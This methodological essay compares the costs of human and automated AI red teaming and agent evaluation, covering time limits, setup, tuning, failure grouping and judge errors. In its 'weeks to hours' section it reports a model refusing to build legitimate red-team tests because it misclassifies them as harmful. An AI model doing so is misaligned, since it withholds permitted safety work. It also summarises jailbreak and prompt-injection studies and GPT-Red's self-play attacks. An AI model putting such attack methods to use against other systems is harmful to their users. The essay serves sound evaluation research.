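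Suppose a machine finds eight failures in the first hour and one in every hour after that, while a person finds none in the first hour and two in every later hour. In a study with a two-hour limit, the machine would lead by 9 to 2. They would be level at 16 failures each after nine hours, and in a study lasting two working days, or 16 hours, the person would lead by 30 to 23.

RE-Bench, published in 2024 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave human experts and AI agents the same seven problems in machine-learning engineering. The agents did better when both had two hours, and the experts did better when both had longer.

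The agents' results depended partly on how they divided their time. A total of eight hours can mean one long run or sixteen 30-minute runs. Some agents in RE-Bench did best with many 30-minute attempts, and others with fewer two-hour ones (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, *OWE-Bench*, 2026).

People are sometimes faster than automated methods. On one Crucible puzzle that called for systematic exploration, Mulla and colleagues report that manual solutions took 3.9 minutes and automated ones 25.8. On another, which required users to connect several systems, automated solutions were about twice as fast, at 82 minutes against 167. These times leave out the hours of users who gave up without a solution. Some of the puzzles also had only one or two automated solutions.

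Sometimes experts and agents take such different amounts of time that it is hard to compare them under the same limit. In *Buildrix* (2026), a benchmark of building-engineering tasks, an agent's run took nine minutes on average, while engineers reported spending between 8 and 160 working hours on each task. The engineers' mean score was 84 and the agents' was 78. All of the engineers' attempts succeeded, compared with 79% of the agents' runs. The engineers could not finish in nine minutes, and an eight-hour limit would leave the agents idle for most of that time unless someone ran them about 50 times and chose the best result. The benchmark therefore compares the results each side had when it stopped, which is reasonable as long as readers can see how long each side took.

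### What newer agents do with more time

The agents in RE-Bench are now two years old. OWE-Bench contains 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours (median 8). It has no human participants, so it can't show whether experts would still overtake the agents, but it shows how much agents' scores keep rising as the limit grows. Cole and colleagues ran six models under limits ranging from 1/128 of the full time to all of it, and every model scored higher with more time.

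The models' ranking also changed as the time limit grew. Scores run from 0 for the starting solution to 100 for an estimate of the best attainable result. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time, which is one hour for a task with an eight-hour limit. The two were level at a quarter of the full time, and Fable led by about 10 points at the full limit.

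This crossover appears only when scores are plotted against time. When Cole and colleagues plotted them against tokens, Astra led at every token count its runs reached. Fable overtook Astra by using more tokens than Astra did at any time limit.

The time limit an agent is given can affect its score even if it never runs out of time. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher on an aircraft-design task and 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges when it was told it had eight hours instead of four. Most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours, and no run in either group reached its limit. With the shorter limit, Opus often stopped work on the aircraft task after about an hour. Another model, GLM-5.3, worked for the same time and got the same score on the aircraft task whether its stated limit was eight hours or sixteen. A stated limit can therefore influence how long an agent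 works before the limit is reached, and agents differ in how they respond to it.

Dividing the time into shorter runs did not help on these tasks. In a randomised test on five of them, Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol either ran once with the full time limit or ran twice with half the limit each time and submitted the result that scored better on practice cases. The single long run scored 5.7 points higher on average. It would still have scored 3.4 points higher if the agents could have chosen the short run with the better final score, which no agent could do in practice.

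*AutoDataBench* (2026), by Luo, Wang and colleagues, found an even larger effect of time on a different kind of work. An agent must write an exercise for training another AI model. The exercise must be sound and new, and the other model must solve it in one to four of six attempts. The score of an exercise that passes depends on how many of the model's known habits it brings out. Luo and colleagues tested one agent, Kimi K3, with limits of 45 and 180 minutes on exercises modelled on three suites of tasks.

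| Suite | 45 minutes | 180 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (office work) | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Terminal-Bench (software and other technical work) | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific computing) | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| All three | 0.184 | 0.541 |

The agent seemed best at office work with the shorter limit and at science with the longer one. It probably improved with more time because it can find out how hard its exercise is only by having the other model attempt it. If one attempt takes most of the available time, the agent has to submit the exercise without knowing its difficulty, so a longer limit makes this testing possible.

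The long runs also used the agent's highest reasoning setting, while the short ones used the default, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reasoning setting from that of the longer time limit. Luo and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that the score rises, not as a measurement of how much. The experiment also used only eight tasks from each suite.

The agent was not noticeably more efficient under the long limit. It used an average of 45.7 minutes per run under the short limit and 139 under the long one, or 244 and 230 minutes per usable exercise. These figures imply about 9 usable exercises from 48 short runs and 29 from 48 long ones. If short runs were independent, four of them would have a 56% chance of producing at least one usable exercise, compared with 60% for one long run. The true figure for four short runs is probably lower, because some exercises are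 harder to write than others. Even so, the near-tripling of the score is weak evidence about which limit makes better use of the time.

More time doesn't always improve a result. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) gave ten models 4, 10 and 20 minutes on each of four data-science competitions. In 17 of the 40 combinations of model and competition, the median result got worse at least once as the limit grew. Each median came from only five runs, so some of these declines are probably due to chance. The agents' instructions also differed between time limits.

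A long run does not necessarily mean careful work. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents on research problems, and the two with the longest median run times, 19.5 and 13.9 hours, were among the lowest scoring.

### Budgets that agents leave unspent

Agents often stop well short of their limits. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent two research questions, each taken from an unpublished paper, and allowed six days and $3,000 of AI model credit per question. People who had written the original papers reviewed the agent's results and rejected both.

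One run used just over a third of its credit and the other about 40%. The agents could check their balance at any time, and their instructions encouraged them to use what was left. One agent declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer rejected the paper again.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the same limits. This agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It had spent most of the money by the time it began to scale up a promising method. All three runs had limits of six days and $3,000, but only this one stopped because the money ran out, and none of them shows what an agent would achieve by using all the time and money.

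Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the first two agents would have done better if they had continued, because the reviewers objected to the agents' reasoning and choice of experiments, not to the number of experiments. That is plausible, but we can't confirm it from these runs. Opus's results on the aircraft task show that an agent may stop early even when it could still improve considerably.

Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they were trained on text about people, who work much more slowly. *AgentTime* (2026) provides mixed evidence for this. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex estimated that they would be no faster than a skilled person on short tasks, but about ten times as fast on long ones. Their estimates therefore seem to account for some difference between agents and people.

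Raising a limit that an agent isn't reaching can still change its behaviour. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), which tests agents on physics and engineering designs, raised one agent's time limit from two hours to four and its limit on design checks from 40 to 60. The agent's average score rose from 9.8% to 15.0%. It used about a third of its allowed checks both times, but the number rose from about 13 to 21, and its working time doubled from 89 minutes to 183. Two of the 16 tasks account for most of the improvement, so it could easily be larger or smaller on another set of tasks.

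Some evaluators tell an agent to continue whenever it stops early. Kirgis and colleagues report that the organisers of PostTrainBench, which tests whether agents can train small language models, did this by hand for GPT-5.5. Prompting the agent to continue gives a better idea of what it can do with the full budget, but the hours a person spends doing so should be included in the total.

### Half an hour per person

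*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), one of the best-known comparisons of human and automated red teaming, illustrates the difficulties with both hours and limits. The study tested four defences on Llama 3 8B, using 240 harmful goals. The human attackers, all experienced red teamers, each had up to 30 minutes per goal. As many as three could attempt the same goal in turn, without seeing each other's work.

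The automated attacks used six existing methods with their default settings. On the three defences that both people and these methods attacked, the share of goals people achieved was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the share achieved by all six methods combined. On the fourth defence, CYGNET, people achieved 70.4% of the goals. The 0% figure for automated attacks on CYGNET comes from its developers' own tests, so it isn't directly comparable.

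Human red teamers had a fixed amount of time and could send any number of messages, while each automated attack stopped after a set number of steps or a set amount of computing. Li and colleagues do not convert between these limits. They describe human red teaming as orders of magnitude more expensive than automated attacks, and warn that a comparison at equal cost might give a different result.

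People could also hold a conversation with the model, while each automated method had to succeed with a single message. That was probably a large advantage, since about 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one message. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, an automated method in the MT-JailBench comparison that can hold conversations, because its developers had not released the code. Two of the six automated methods had a different advantage, since they could use the model's internal calculations, which the people couldn't see. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gap came from human skill, how much from the extra messages and how much from the time allowed.

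The human hours are also hard to work out from the published times, which are averages for successful attacks only. These averages range from 12.6 to 17.3 minutes, depending on the defence. On CYGNET, the average was 16.5 minutes. If each goal had one attempt and every failure used the full half hour, the 240 goals would take about 82 hours, or 29 minutes for each goal achieved. Second and third attempts would add to this, as would reviewers' time.

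Failures took up far more of the time in a second experiment. Li and colleagues asked the red teamers to recover biological knowledge that another defence, called RMU, was supposed to have removed from a model. The red teamers had no technical experience in biosecurity and found 30 minutes too short, so Li and colleagues removed the limit on each attempt and ended the experiment after 240 total hours of work.

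A successful submission took 20.5 minutes on average, so even if people had succeeded on all 43 questions, these submissions would account for only about 15 of the 240 hours. The rest presumably went on failed attempts and on work that the submission times did not include. With at most 43 successes, the total comes to at least 5.6 expert hours per success, around 16 times the average time of a successful submission. Specialists in biology might have needed fewer hours, though each hour would probably have cost more.

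These gaps matter less for the main conclusion, that the defences were weaker than their developers' tests suggested. Showing that only requires an attacker with realistic resources to succeed, and half an hour of a person's time is realistic. Li and colleagues say that the results don't show human red teaming to be superior. To show that people find more for the same effort, a study would have to report total human hours and total computing, and include automated attacks that can also hold a conversation.

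### Sixty hours against two years

The comparison is harder still when nobody recorded the human experts' hours. HAWK is a method for producing digital signatures that was designed to resist quantum computers, and it was a candidate for a US standard. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, took 60 hours to find an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. HAWK had by then survived two years of expert review.

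The two years are elapsed time, and nobody seems to have counted the hours that reviewers spent on HAWK. The fact that two years contain about 17,500 hours therefore doesn't show that the model was nearly 300 times as fast. Two years of expert review could mean 1,000 expert hours, if 20 cryptographers each worked for 50 hours, or 45, if three people each worked for 15. The second total is less than the model needed.

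The 60 hours are also incomplete, because they count the model's time but not the researcher's. The model may have drawn on analyses that earlier reviewers had published, in which case some of their hours contributed to its success. HAWK attracted attention because the attack worked, so an estimate of the hours a model needs to break a scheme like this would have to include any time it spent on schemes it failed to break.

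Regardless of the hours spent, the model found a serious weakness that the experts had missed. It is unknown whether the same experts would have found it with another 60 hours of concentrated work. A fair comparison would have required all reviewers, including those who found nothing, to log their time on HAWK from the beginning.

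## Setup effort: training, tools, tuning and recruitment

The 60 hours that Claude Mythos Preview spent on HAWK do not include any of the work that made the search possible, from training the model to educating the researcher. Human and machine evaluators both rely on such work, most of which happens before anyone starts counting hours or queries. The table lists the main items.

| | For a machine | For people |
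|---|---|---|
| Skill | Training or adapting a model | Finding and recruiting suitable testers |
| Tools | Attack software, a connection to the target, an automated judge | A testing interface, a way to record and judge results |
| Direction | Prompts and settings, revised until they work well | Instructions, examples and practice |
| Motivation | None | Pay or prizes |
| Earlier knowledge | The training of the underlying model, published attacks | Education, experience with similar systems |

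Some setup work helps both human and machine evaluators. Before the public prompt-injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the organisers worked with AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute to write 41 scenarios. They also built a web interface and ran a pilot round with four of the scenarios, which they left out of the main results. They used lessons from earlier competitions to set the pass mark for their automated judge. OpenAI later tested GPT-Red on a replica of this competition, so GPT-Red's result also depended on the organisers' work.

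The same item can be a setup cost for one evaluator and a running cost for another. The organisers plan further competitions with new scenarios each time, so writing scenarios is a running cost for them. The $40,000 in prizes is also a running cost if they offer it every time.

### The break-even number of campaigns

Suppose a machine costs $60,000 to set up and $3,000 per campaign, while a human team costs $5,000 to set up and $8,000 per campaign. If both find the same failures, their total costs are equal after

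(machine setup − human setup) / (human running cost − machine running cost)

campaigns. Here that is $55,000 divided by $5,000, or 11.

| Campaigns | Human team, total | Machine, total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $13,000 | $63,000 |
| 5 | $45,000 | $75,000 |
| 11 | $93,000 | $93,000 |
| 20 | $165,000 | $120,000 |

A company that tests a new release every month would break even in less than a year. One that tests a single product once a year would need 11 years, and the machine would probably be obsolete long before then.

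The same formula works for hours. In the invented example at the start, setup took 20 expert hours for the human team and 300 for the machine. Each campaign then took 200 hours for the human team and 100 for the machine. Dividing the machine's 280 extra setup hours by the 100 hours it saves per campaign gives a break-even number of 2.8, so the machine has used fewer expert hours in total after three campaigns. This calculation ignores the machine's $40,000 of computing and its larger number of findings, the second of which would favour the machine.

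### What OpenAI spent on GPT-Red

GPT-Red is the clearest example of a machine evaluator that required a very large setup effort. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained it through self-play, in which an attacking model and several defending models train against each other, so each side has to improve as the other does. They adapted many of OpenAI's existing training tasks for this purpose, including web browsing, email and programming. They had also trained weaker versions of the attacker over the previous six months.

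Wallace and colleagues compare the computing used for the final run with that used for OpenAI's recent production models, but don't report it in dollars or processor-hours, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a break-even number.

Even with a dollar figure, it would be hard to decide how much of the cost to assign to testing. OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to make its own models more secure, and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. If the company would have paid for GPT-Red's training anyway, also using it as an evaluator adds little cost. An organisation that wanted only an evaluator would have to justify the whole cost by the test results.

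GPT-5.5 also beat people once it had access to the target, so part of GPT-Red's lead over them requires no special training. For someone deciding whether to train a specialist attacker, the useful comparison is between GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 with access, because it measures how much the additional training helps. GPT-Red tended to make more test queries than GPT-5.5, but that doesn't fully explain its lead, because it also had a higher success rate after the same number of queries.

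The benefit may also be short-lived. After OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-Red's success rate against it on the replica fell below 4%. OpenAI plans to train stronger attackers, so some of the setup cost will recur with new generations of models. The attacks that people wrote for the competition also no longer worked when OpenAI reran them on GPT-5.6, and the only apparent success was a grading error. People can try to write new attacks without another training run, but nobody has reported how well they would do against GPT-5.6 with the same time and access as GPT-Red.

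### What the 13% counts

OpenAI's announcement presents GPT-Red's 84% and the human red teamers' 13% against GPT-5.1 as shares of scenarios. In the technical paper, Wallace and colleagues call the measure "average attack success rate" but don't explain what they averaged. The competition's results help narrow down what the 13% could mean.

In the competition, an attempt was one attack tried on one model. Participants saw the model's reply, then decided whether to submit the attack for judging. Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. The table compares four possible meanings of the 13% with the published results.

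| What the 13% might count | Result in the competition paper |
|---|---|
| Successes per attempt | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |
| Scenarios that at least one person broke | 35.1% to 100%, depending on the model |
| Successes per submission | 12.8%, all 13 models combined |
| Successful human attacks that worked when rerun | 2.5% to 53%, depending on the model |

The rates per attempt are too low to match OpenAI's result, and the shares of scenarios broken are too high. Successes per submission come to almost exactly 13%, but that figure combines all the models, while OpenAI's is for GPT-5.1 alone, so the match may be a coincidence.

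OpenAI may instead have rerun a collection of human attacks on GPT-5.1, as it did on GPT-5.6. That would put people at a disadvantage, because they wrote most of those attacks for other models. Of the 2,679 successful attacks that Dziemian and colleagues selected for reruns, only 109 came from work on GPT-5.1. OpenAI doesn't say in its documents which of these measures, if any, it used.

If the 84% is a share of scenarios and the 13% is a share of submissions, the two success rates aren't directly comparable. Together, the participants broke at least 35.1% of the scenarios on every model, so they may have come much closer to GPT-Red than the published comparison suggests.

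The documents also don't fully describe what each side could use. People saw the model's replies before submitting, and Dziemian and colleagues mention no limit on attempts. But GPT-5.1 was included only in the second of the two main rounds and received fewer attempts than any other model. GPT-Red could also test attacks before submitting a final one. Its testing tool could return a full record of the target's actions, the probabilities the target assigned to its words, and feedback from automated judges. GPT-Red could also write programs that tested many variations at once. OpenAI says GPT-Red had a limited number of queries but doesn't give the limit for this test.

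A test on fixed scenarios also doesn't measure people's ability to think of new ones, where OpenAI's caveat suggests they may have an advantage. GPT-Red is probably a much stronger attacker than the typical participant on tasks like these, but the 13% is too poorly defined to show how much stronger.

### Analysis before fuzzing

Directed fuzzing raises the same question about setup on a smaller scale. A directed fuzzer tries to reach a particular point in a program, for example to reproduce a reported crash or test a repair. Most of these fuzzers first analyse the program's code so they can tell which inputs are getting closer to that point. Researchers usually compare them by the time from the start of fuzzing to triggering the bug. They often leave out the analysis time, arguing that the analysis happens once and its time can be spread over later runs.

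Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Locus* that timing only the fuzzing can be misleading. Their system, also called Locus, uses a language model to add checks to a program's code. The checks work with any fuzzer and stop a run early if it can no longer reach the bug. Zhu and colleagues tested Locus with eight fuzzers on 28 known bugs and reported the preparation time separately. With AFL++, Locus shortened the average fuzzing time on every bug.

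Average preparation time ranged from about 8 to 23 minutes, depending on the program. The table adds these averages to the published times for AFL++.

| | AFL++ alone | With Locus, fuzzing only | With Locus, including preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bug in an audio library | 451 s | 19 s | 517 s |
| A bug in an encryption library | 23,533 s | 1,583 s | 2,937 s |
| All 28 bugs | 84 hours | 51 hours | 56 hours |

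On the audio bug, Locus makes the fuzzing about 24 times as fast but the whole job slightly slower. With preparation included, Locus saves time on 18 of the 28 bugs and loses time on the other ten, each of which AFL++ alone finds in less than half an hour. Preparation hardly matters on slow bugs, and the total time for all 28 still falls by a third. A user who doesn't know whether a bug will be slow could start AFL++ immediately and prepare Locus while it runs.

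Older tools can need far more preparation. AFLGo, a directed fuzzer, took nearly seven hours on average to analyse the encryption library, then found one of the library's bugs in less than four minutes. AFL, which doesn't do this analysis, found the same bug in 90 seconds. On the largest program, AFLGo and two other directed fuzzers didn't finish preparing within 24 hours.

For the audio bug, preparation takes 498 seconds and each run saves 432 seconds, so Locus breaks even after about 1.2 runs. It would save time overall if someone ran the fuzzer twice. An experiment that repeats every run ten times easily passes this point, but a developer who has already reproduced a bug has little reason to reproduce it again. Locus also prepares the program for one particular bug, so a developer looking for a different one has to repeat at least part of the preparation. Several machines searching for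 the same bug could share it.

Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *HF-DGF*, point out that the analysis usually has to be repeated, because developers who test continuously must rerun it after every code change. They designed their directed fuzzer, HF-DGF, with a faster analysis, which took about a forty-fifth as long as AFLGo's on average. Even so, their 24-hour limit covers only the fuzzing, and they report the analysis time separately.

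Work that recurs with every change belongs in the running cost. In the dollar example, suppose each campaign tests a new version of the target and the machine needs $2,000 of extra preparation each time. Its running cost rises from $3,000 to $5,000, and the break-even number rises from 11 campaigns to a little over 18. If the extra preparation costs $5,000 or more, the machine never breaks even. The same adjustment applies to people if they need new instructions or practice for each version.

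### Unequal tuning

Tuning means trying different settings and keeping those that work best. In machine learning, these settings include how quickly a model adjusts during training and how many layers it has. Tuning is easy to leave out of a cost comparison because the final experiment uses only the chosen settings. A researcher may try hundreds of settings for a new method and only a few for the methods it is compared with.

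Dodge and colleagues (2019) found in *Show Your Work* that the amount of tuning can change which method performs better. They compared logistic regression, a simple statistical method, with a neural network on sorting text into five categories. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy when they tried up to ten randomly chosen settings for each method, but the neural network did better with more than ten.

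An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the simple method always scores 40%, while the neural network scores 45% with one setting in 15 and 35% with the rest. The chance of finding a good setting in n tries follows the same formula as success within k tries, so the network's expected best score is

35 + 10 × (1 − (14/15)^n).

The network's expected best result is 37.9% after five settings, passes 40% at the eleventh, and reaches 44.7% after fifty. The simple method needs no tuning, so a comparison at any single tuning budget misses either its early advantage or the network's later one.

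Dodge and colleagues recommend plotting the expected score of the best setting against the number of settings tried. Readers can use this curve to find the expected score for the amount of tuning they can do. The curve is hard to estimate because few researchers can repeat the whole tuning process many times. *Show Your Work* includes a method for estimating it from a single set of trials, and *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) examines that method in detail.

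Reusing a small set of trials can give a misleading estimate. Suppose a researcher has tried ten settings and estimates the expected best score from ten trials by drawing ten scores at random from that set, allowing repeats. About 35% of these samples of ten will miss the highest score, so the estimate will tend to be too low.

In red teaming, prompts and search settings need the same kind of tuning. The six automated methods in Li and colleagues' comparison ran with default settings, while the experienced human red teamers could adapt to each goal. More tuning might have reduced the gap, though nobody has tested how much. Feffer and colleagues' simulations with different instructions suggest that people may also benefit from preparation.

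The hours and computing spent on tuning are a fairer basis for comparing the two sides than the number of tuning trials, because one trial may be a prompt change that takes a minute and another a training run that takes a week. An evaluator should also tune on different goals from those in the final test. If someone tries fifty prompts on the test goals and reports the best result, that result is probably partly due to luck.

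A competing tool can also do badly because of a configuration mistake. When Lyu and colleagues ran AFL++, it triggered only one of their 41 bugs. They suspected a configuration problem and left AFL++ out of the comparison. If they had included that result, HF-DGF would have seemed to beat AFL++ easily. In the tests of Locus, on different programs, AFL++ found all 28 bugs.

### From weeks to hours

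The claim that an AI agent reduces red teaming from weeks to hours depends heavily on when timing starts. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, published in May 2026, gives a time of three hours, measured from a person's first instruction to Dreadnode's agent to the finished report on 68 goals. The agent chose from an existing library of more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways to rewrite a prompt and 130 scoring methods. The goals came from datasets Dreadnode had already prepared.

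The weeks include the time people spend assembling the attacks and scoring methods themselves, and rebuilding them when the results are poor. The three hours mostly exclude this setup. The paper also doesn't report a timed manual test of the same model, so only the three-hour figure was measured.

Suppose a human team spends ten working days building its tests and two days running them. If it can reuse the tests on the next model, the second campaign takes only two days. The agent would still be faster, but the comparison would be two days against three hours. If the team has to rebuild its tests for every new model, as Dreadnode's researchers argue often happens, it spends the ten days again each time, and the claim becomes more reasonable.

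The case study was also small, with three attack methods and five ways of presenting each prompt, including leaving it unchanged. The paper acknowledges that a full assessment takes days, and that nobody has formally compared the agent's choice of strategies with an expert's. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who co-wrote the paper, says in Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* that skilled people still do better at complex social engineering and unfamiliar kinds of attack.

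Dheekonda also describes how the model running the agent sometimes refuses to build legitimate tests because it classifies the request as harmful. The case study used a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI for this reason. Finding a capable model that will build the tests takes time, and an evaluator may have to repeat the search when a provider changes its safeguards.

The agent probably saves a great deal of work for someone who already has the software. Dreadnode's library is open source, so a new user has to install and learn it but doesn't have to write 45 attacks. The evidence supports the claim that one person can now run a limited assessment of a mid-sized model in an afternoon, but not that the agent does in hours what an expert team does in weeks.

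### Whose setup cost is sunk

A good argument for leaving past setup out of a comparison is that it is a sunk cost, meaning money that can't be recovered, and sunk costs shouldn't affect later decisions. OpenAI has already trained GPT-Red, so the training bill is the same whether it uses GPT-Red or a human team for its next test. Only future costs matter to that choice, including any retraining the new target requires.

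The argument doesn't apply to an organisation that hasn't chosen a method yet. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, so another company wanting the same capability would have to train its own attacker. In the dollar example, an owner who has already built the machine pays $3,000 for the next campaign, compared with at least $8,000 for people. A newcomer planning four campaigns would pay $72,000 for the machine or $37,000 for people. The owner should use the machine and the newcomer should hire people, even though the methods and prices are the same for both.

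Renting can change the newcomer's decision. If the owner charged $4,000 per campaign, the newcomer would pay $7,000 including running costs, and the machine would be cheaper from the first campaign. The owner would recover the $60,000 after 15 rentals.

Including a model's training cost can be fair even though nobody adds the cost of a security expert's degree to the cost of a campaign, because the expert's fee already reflects some of the cost of acquiring those skills. In the same way, the price of using GPT-5.5 can help OpenAI recover the cost of training it, so an evaluator who pays a market price for a service shouldn't add the provider's setup cost again. GPT-Red has no market price. Comparing only its running cost with the fees of hired experts therefore treats its training as free while counting at least part of the cost of theirs.

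## Checking cost: counting distinct, confirmed failures

A large automated campaign may report thousands of successes, many of them false or repeats of one weakness. A developer who wants to repair a model learns nothing from a false report and little from the thousandth example of the same problem. For that developer, the most useful measure is

(cost of testing + cost of checking) / number of distinct, confirmed failures.

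Suppose a machine reports 1,000 failures for $2,000 and a human team reports 30 for $6,000. The machine is 100 times cheaper per report, at $2 against $200. Checking costs another $10 per report and shows that the machine's reports contain 8 distinct weaknesses and the team's contain 15. Including checking, the cost per distinct weakness is $1,500 for the machine and $420 for the team.

Counting distinct failures is difficult because someone has to decide when two failures are the same. The count also gives a trivial failure the same weight as a severe one.

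### From 57,142 crashes to nine bugs

In ordinary software, a fix can show whether two failures are the same bug. Klees and colleagues treat two crashing inputs as one bug if a single minimal fix stops both crashes. They tested this on cxxfilt, a program that turns encoded C++ names into readable ones. In repeated 24-hour runs, the fuzzers AFL and AFLFast had found 57,142 crashing inputs. All counted as "unique" under AFL's own rule, which compares the paths inputs take through the program.

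Developers had fixed most of the bugs in the years since that version. Klees and colleagues built 812 versions of the program, covering each relevant change, and ran every input on every version to see which change stopped each crash. Nine fixes accounted for all but about 100 of the inputs. Three of the nine bugs accounted for 98% of the inputs and turned up in every run, while another accounted for only two inputs.

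AFLFast found far more crashing inputs per run than AFL, a difference that would arise by chance about once in ten billion times. It found only slightly more bugs, a difference that would arise by chance about 7% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold for significance. AFLFast would therefore look much better than AFL on cost per crash but only slightly better on cost per bug.

This result comes from one program. The count of nine bugs could also be slightly off, because a single change may fix two bugs. Klees and colleagues split one batch of changes into five fixes by hand. But a small miscount can't explain a ratio of more than 6,000 crashes per bug.

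Researchers testing a current program don't have years of later fixes to consult, so they use shortcuts such as grouping crashes by the last few functions the program was running. On cxxfilt this gave 595 groups. If a person needs five minutes to examine a crash, checking one from each group takes about 50 hours, compared with about 4,760 hours for all of them. But the shortcut can hide bugs, since about 16% of the groups contained crashes from more than one bug. The bug with only two inputs had no group to itself, so someone checking one crash per group could easily have missed it.

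### Grouping failures in AI red teaming

An AI model has no faulty line of code to correct, so researchers usually group successful prompts by how similar they are in meaning. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) had several automated methods write 1,024 prompts each for a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, then used a program to sort the successful ones into groups. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published averages.

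| Method | Prompts that succeeded | Groups | Prompts per success | Prompts per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 | 1.1 | 341 |
| GFN | 93.8% | 18 | 1.1 | 58 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Stable-GFN | 92.6% | 134 | 1.1 | 7.6 |

Jailbreak-R1 needs about 12 times as many prompts per success as PPO, but PPO needs 25 times as many prompts per group as Jailbreak-R1. The table doesn't compare the two methods fairly, because Jailbreak-R1 used a larger attacking model and wasn't trained on this target. A high success rate can also come with little variety on larger targets. *OpenRT* (2026) reports that one method succeeded 97.5% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with very similar prompts.

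The number of groups also depends on the sorting program. In one run, GFN had 962 successes and Jailbreak-R1 had 79. The main program sorted these into 15 and 78 groups, respectively. Another program, HDBSCAN, found 18 and 8, which reverses the ranking. HDBSCAN looks for clusters of similar items, so it leaves out most successes that resemble no others.

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) sorted one set of successes into 14 groups by topic and 9 by tactic. A more aggressive setting produced more successes, which formed 24 topic groups but covered about the same range of harms. A method can therefore increase its group count just by producing more successes.

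A closer equivalent of the test on cxxfilt is to train the target to refuse one method's prompts and then see whether another method still works. When Kwon and colleagues trained the target on GFN's prompts, Stable-GFN still succeeded 22.5% of the time. When they trained it on Stable-GFN's prompts, GFN succeeded 0.03% of the time. Stable-GFN therefore seems to have found nearly all the failures GFN found, as well as others that GFN missed.

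This test's results don't always match the number of groups. After the target was trained on Jailbreak-R1's prompts, which formed 75 groups, Stable-GFN still succeeded 56% of the time. That training protected the target less than training on GFN's 18 groups did, possibly because Jailbreak-R1 had few successes, which the researchers repeated to fill out the training data. Retraining is also much less precise than a small fix to a program, and may remove several unrelated weaknesses at once.

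The best rule for grouping failures depends on what the developer will do next. Someone who plans to filter certain topics should group by topic, and someone who plans to retrain the model should group by what retraining fixes. A fair comparison needs one rule for both human and machine evaluators, chosen before anyone sees the results. Researchers can then plot cost against the number of distinct failures found. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) similarly measures how many queries it takes to find one, two or more unique successes.

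Repeats still have some value. If thousands of different prompts exploit one weakness, ordinary users are more likely to run into it than if only two do.

### Severe and minor failures

Even with perfect grouping, a rude reply and usable instructions for a weapon each count as one failure. Suppose two evaluators each spend $10,000. One finds a severe failure and two minor ones, and the other finds 20 minor ones. The cost per failure is $3,333 for the first and $500 for the second. But if a severe failure matters more than 18 minor ones, the first evaluator did better.

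There is no agreed way to weigh severe failures against minor ones, so a single weighted total hides a choice of weights that readers may disagree with. Reporting the number of failures at each severity level lets readers apply their own weights. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), which compares an automated system with manual testing at a matched budget, reports the severity of the system's findings. Severe failures are usually rare, though, so if one evaluator finds one and the other finds none, the difference could easily be luck.

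### False reports when successes are rare

A judge, whether a person or a model, can miss a real success or report one that didn't happen. Let α be the true success rate. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of unsuccessful attempts that it wrongly reports as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the result as

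expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose 1% of attempts succeed, and the judge catches 90% of successes but mistakenly counts 2% of unsuccessful attempts as successes. The measured success rate is 0.9% + 1.98%, or about 2.9%. The judge classifies about 98% of attempts correctly, but about two thirds of the successes it reports are false because there are 99 unsuccessful attempts for every real success.

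This puts methods that rely on many cheap attempts at a disadvantage. The next table applies the same judge to a hypothetical human team and a hypothetical machine, assuming a person takes ten minutes to check each report.

| | Human team | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 200 | 100,000 |
| True success rate | 30% | 1% |
| Real successes reported | 54 | 900 |
| False reports | 3 | 1,980 |
| Total checking time | 9.5 hours | 480 hours |
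| Checking time per confirmed success | 11 minutes | 32 minutes |

The problem is worse when a study counts a goal as achieved if any of k tries succeeds. If the judge has an FPR of 2% and its mistakes are independent, a target that never misbehaves would appear to fail on 64% of goals within 50 tries. In practice, a judge probably repeats the same mistake on similar responses, which would lower that figure.

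In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people graded 6,642 responses from real attacks, all of which an automated judge had already marked as harmful. Best-of-N, which made up to 10,000 attempts per goal, had the highest measured success rate in one comparison. The researchers then multiplied each method's rate by the share of its reported successes that people had confirmed, and Best-of-N fell to last place.

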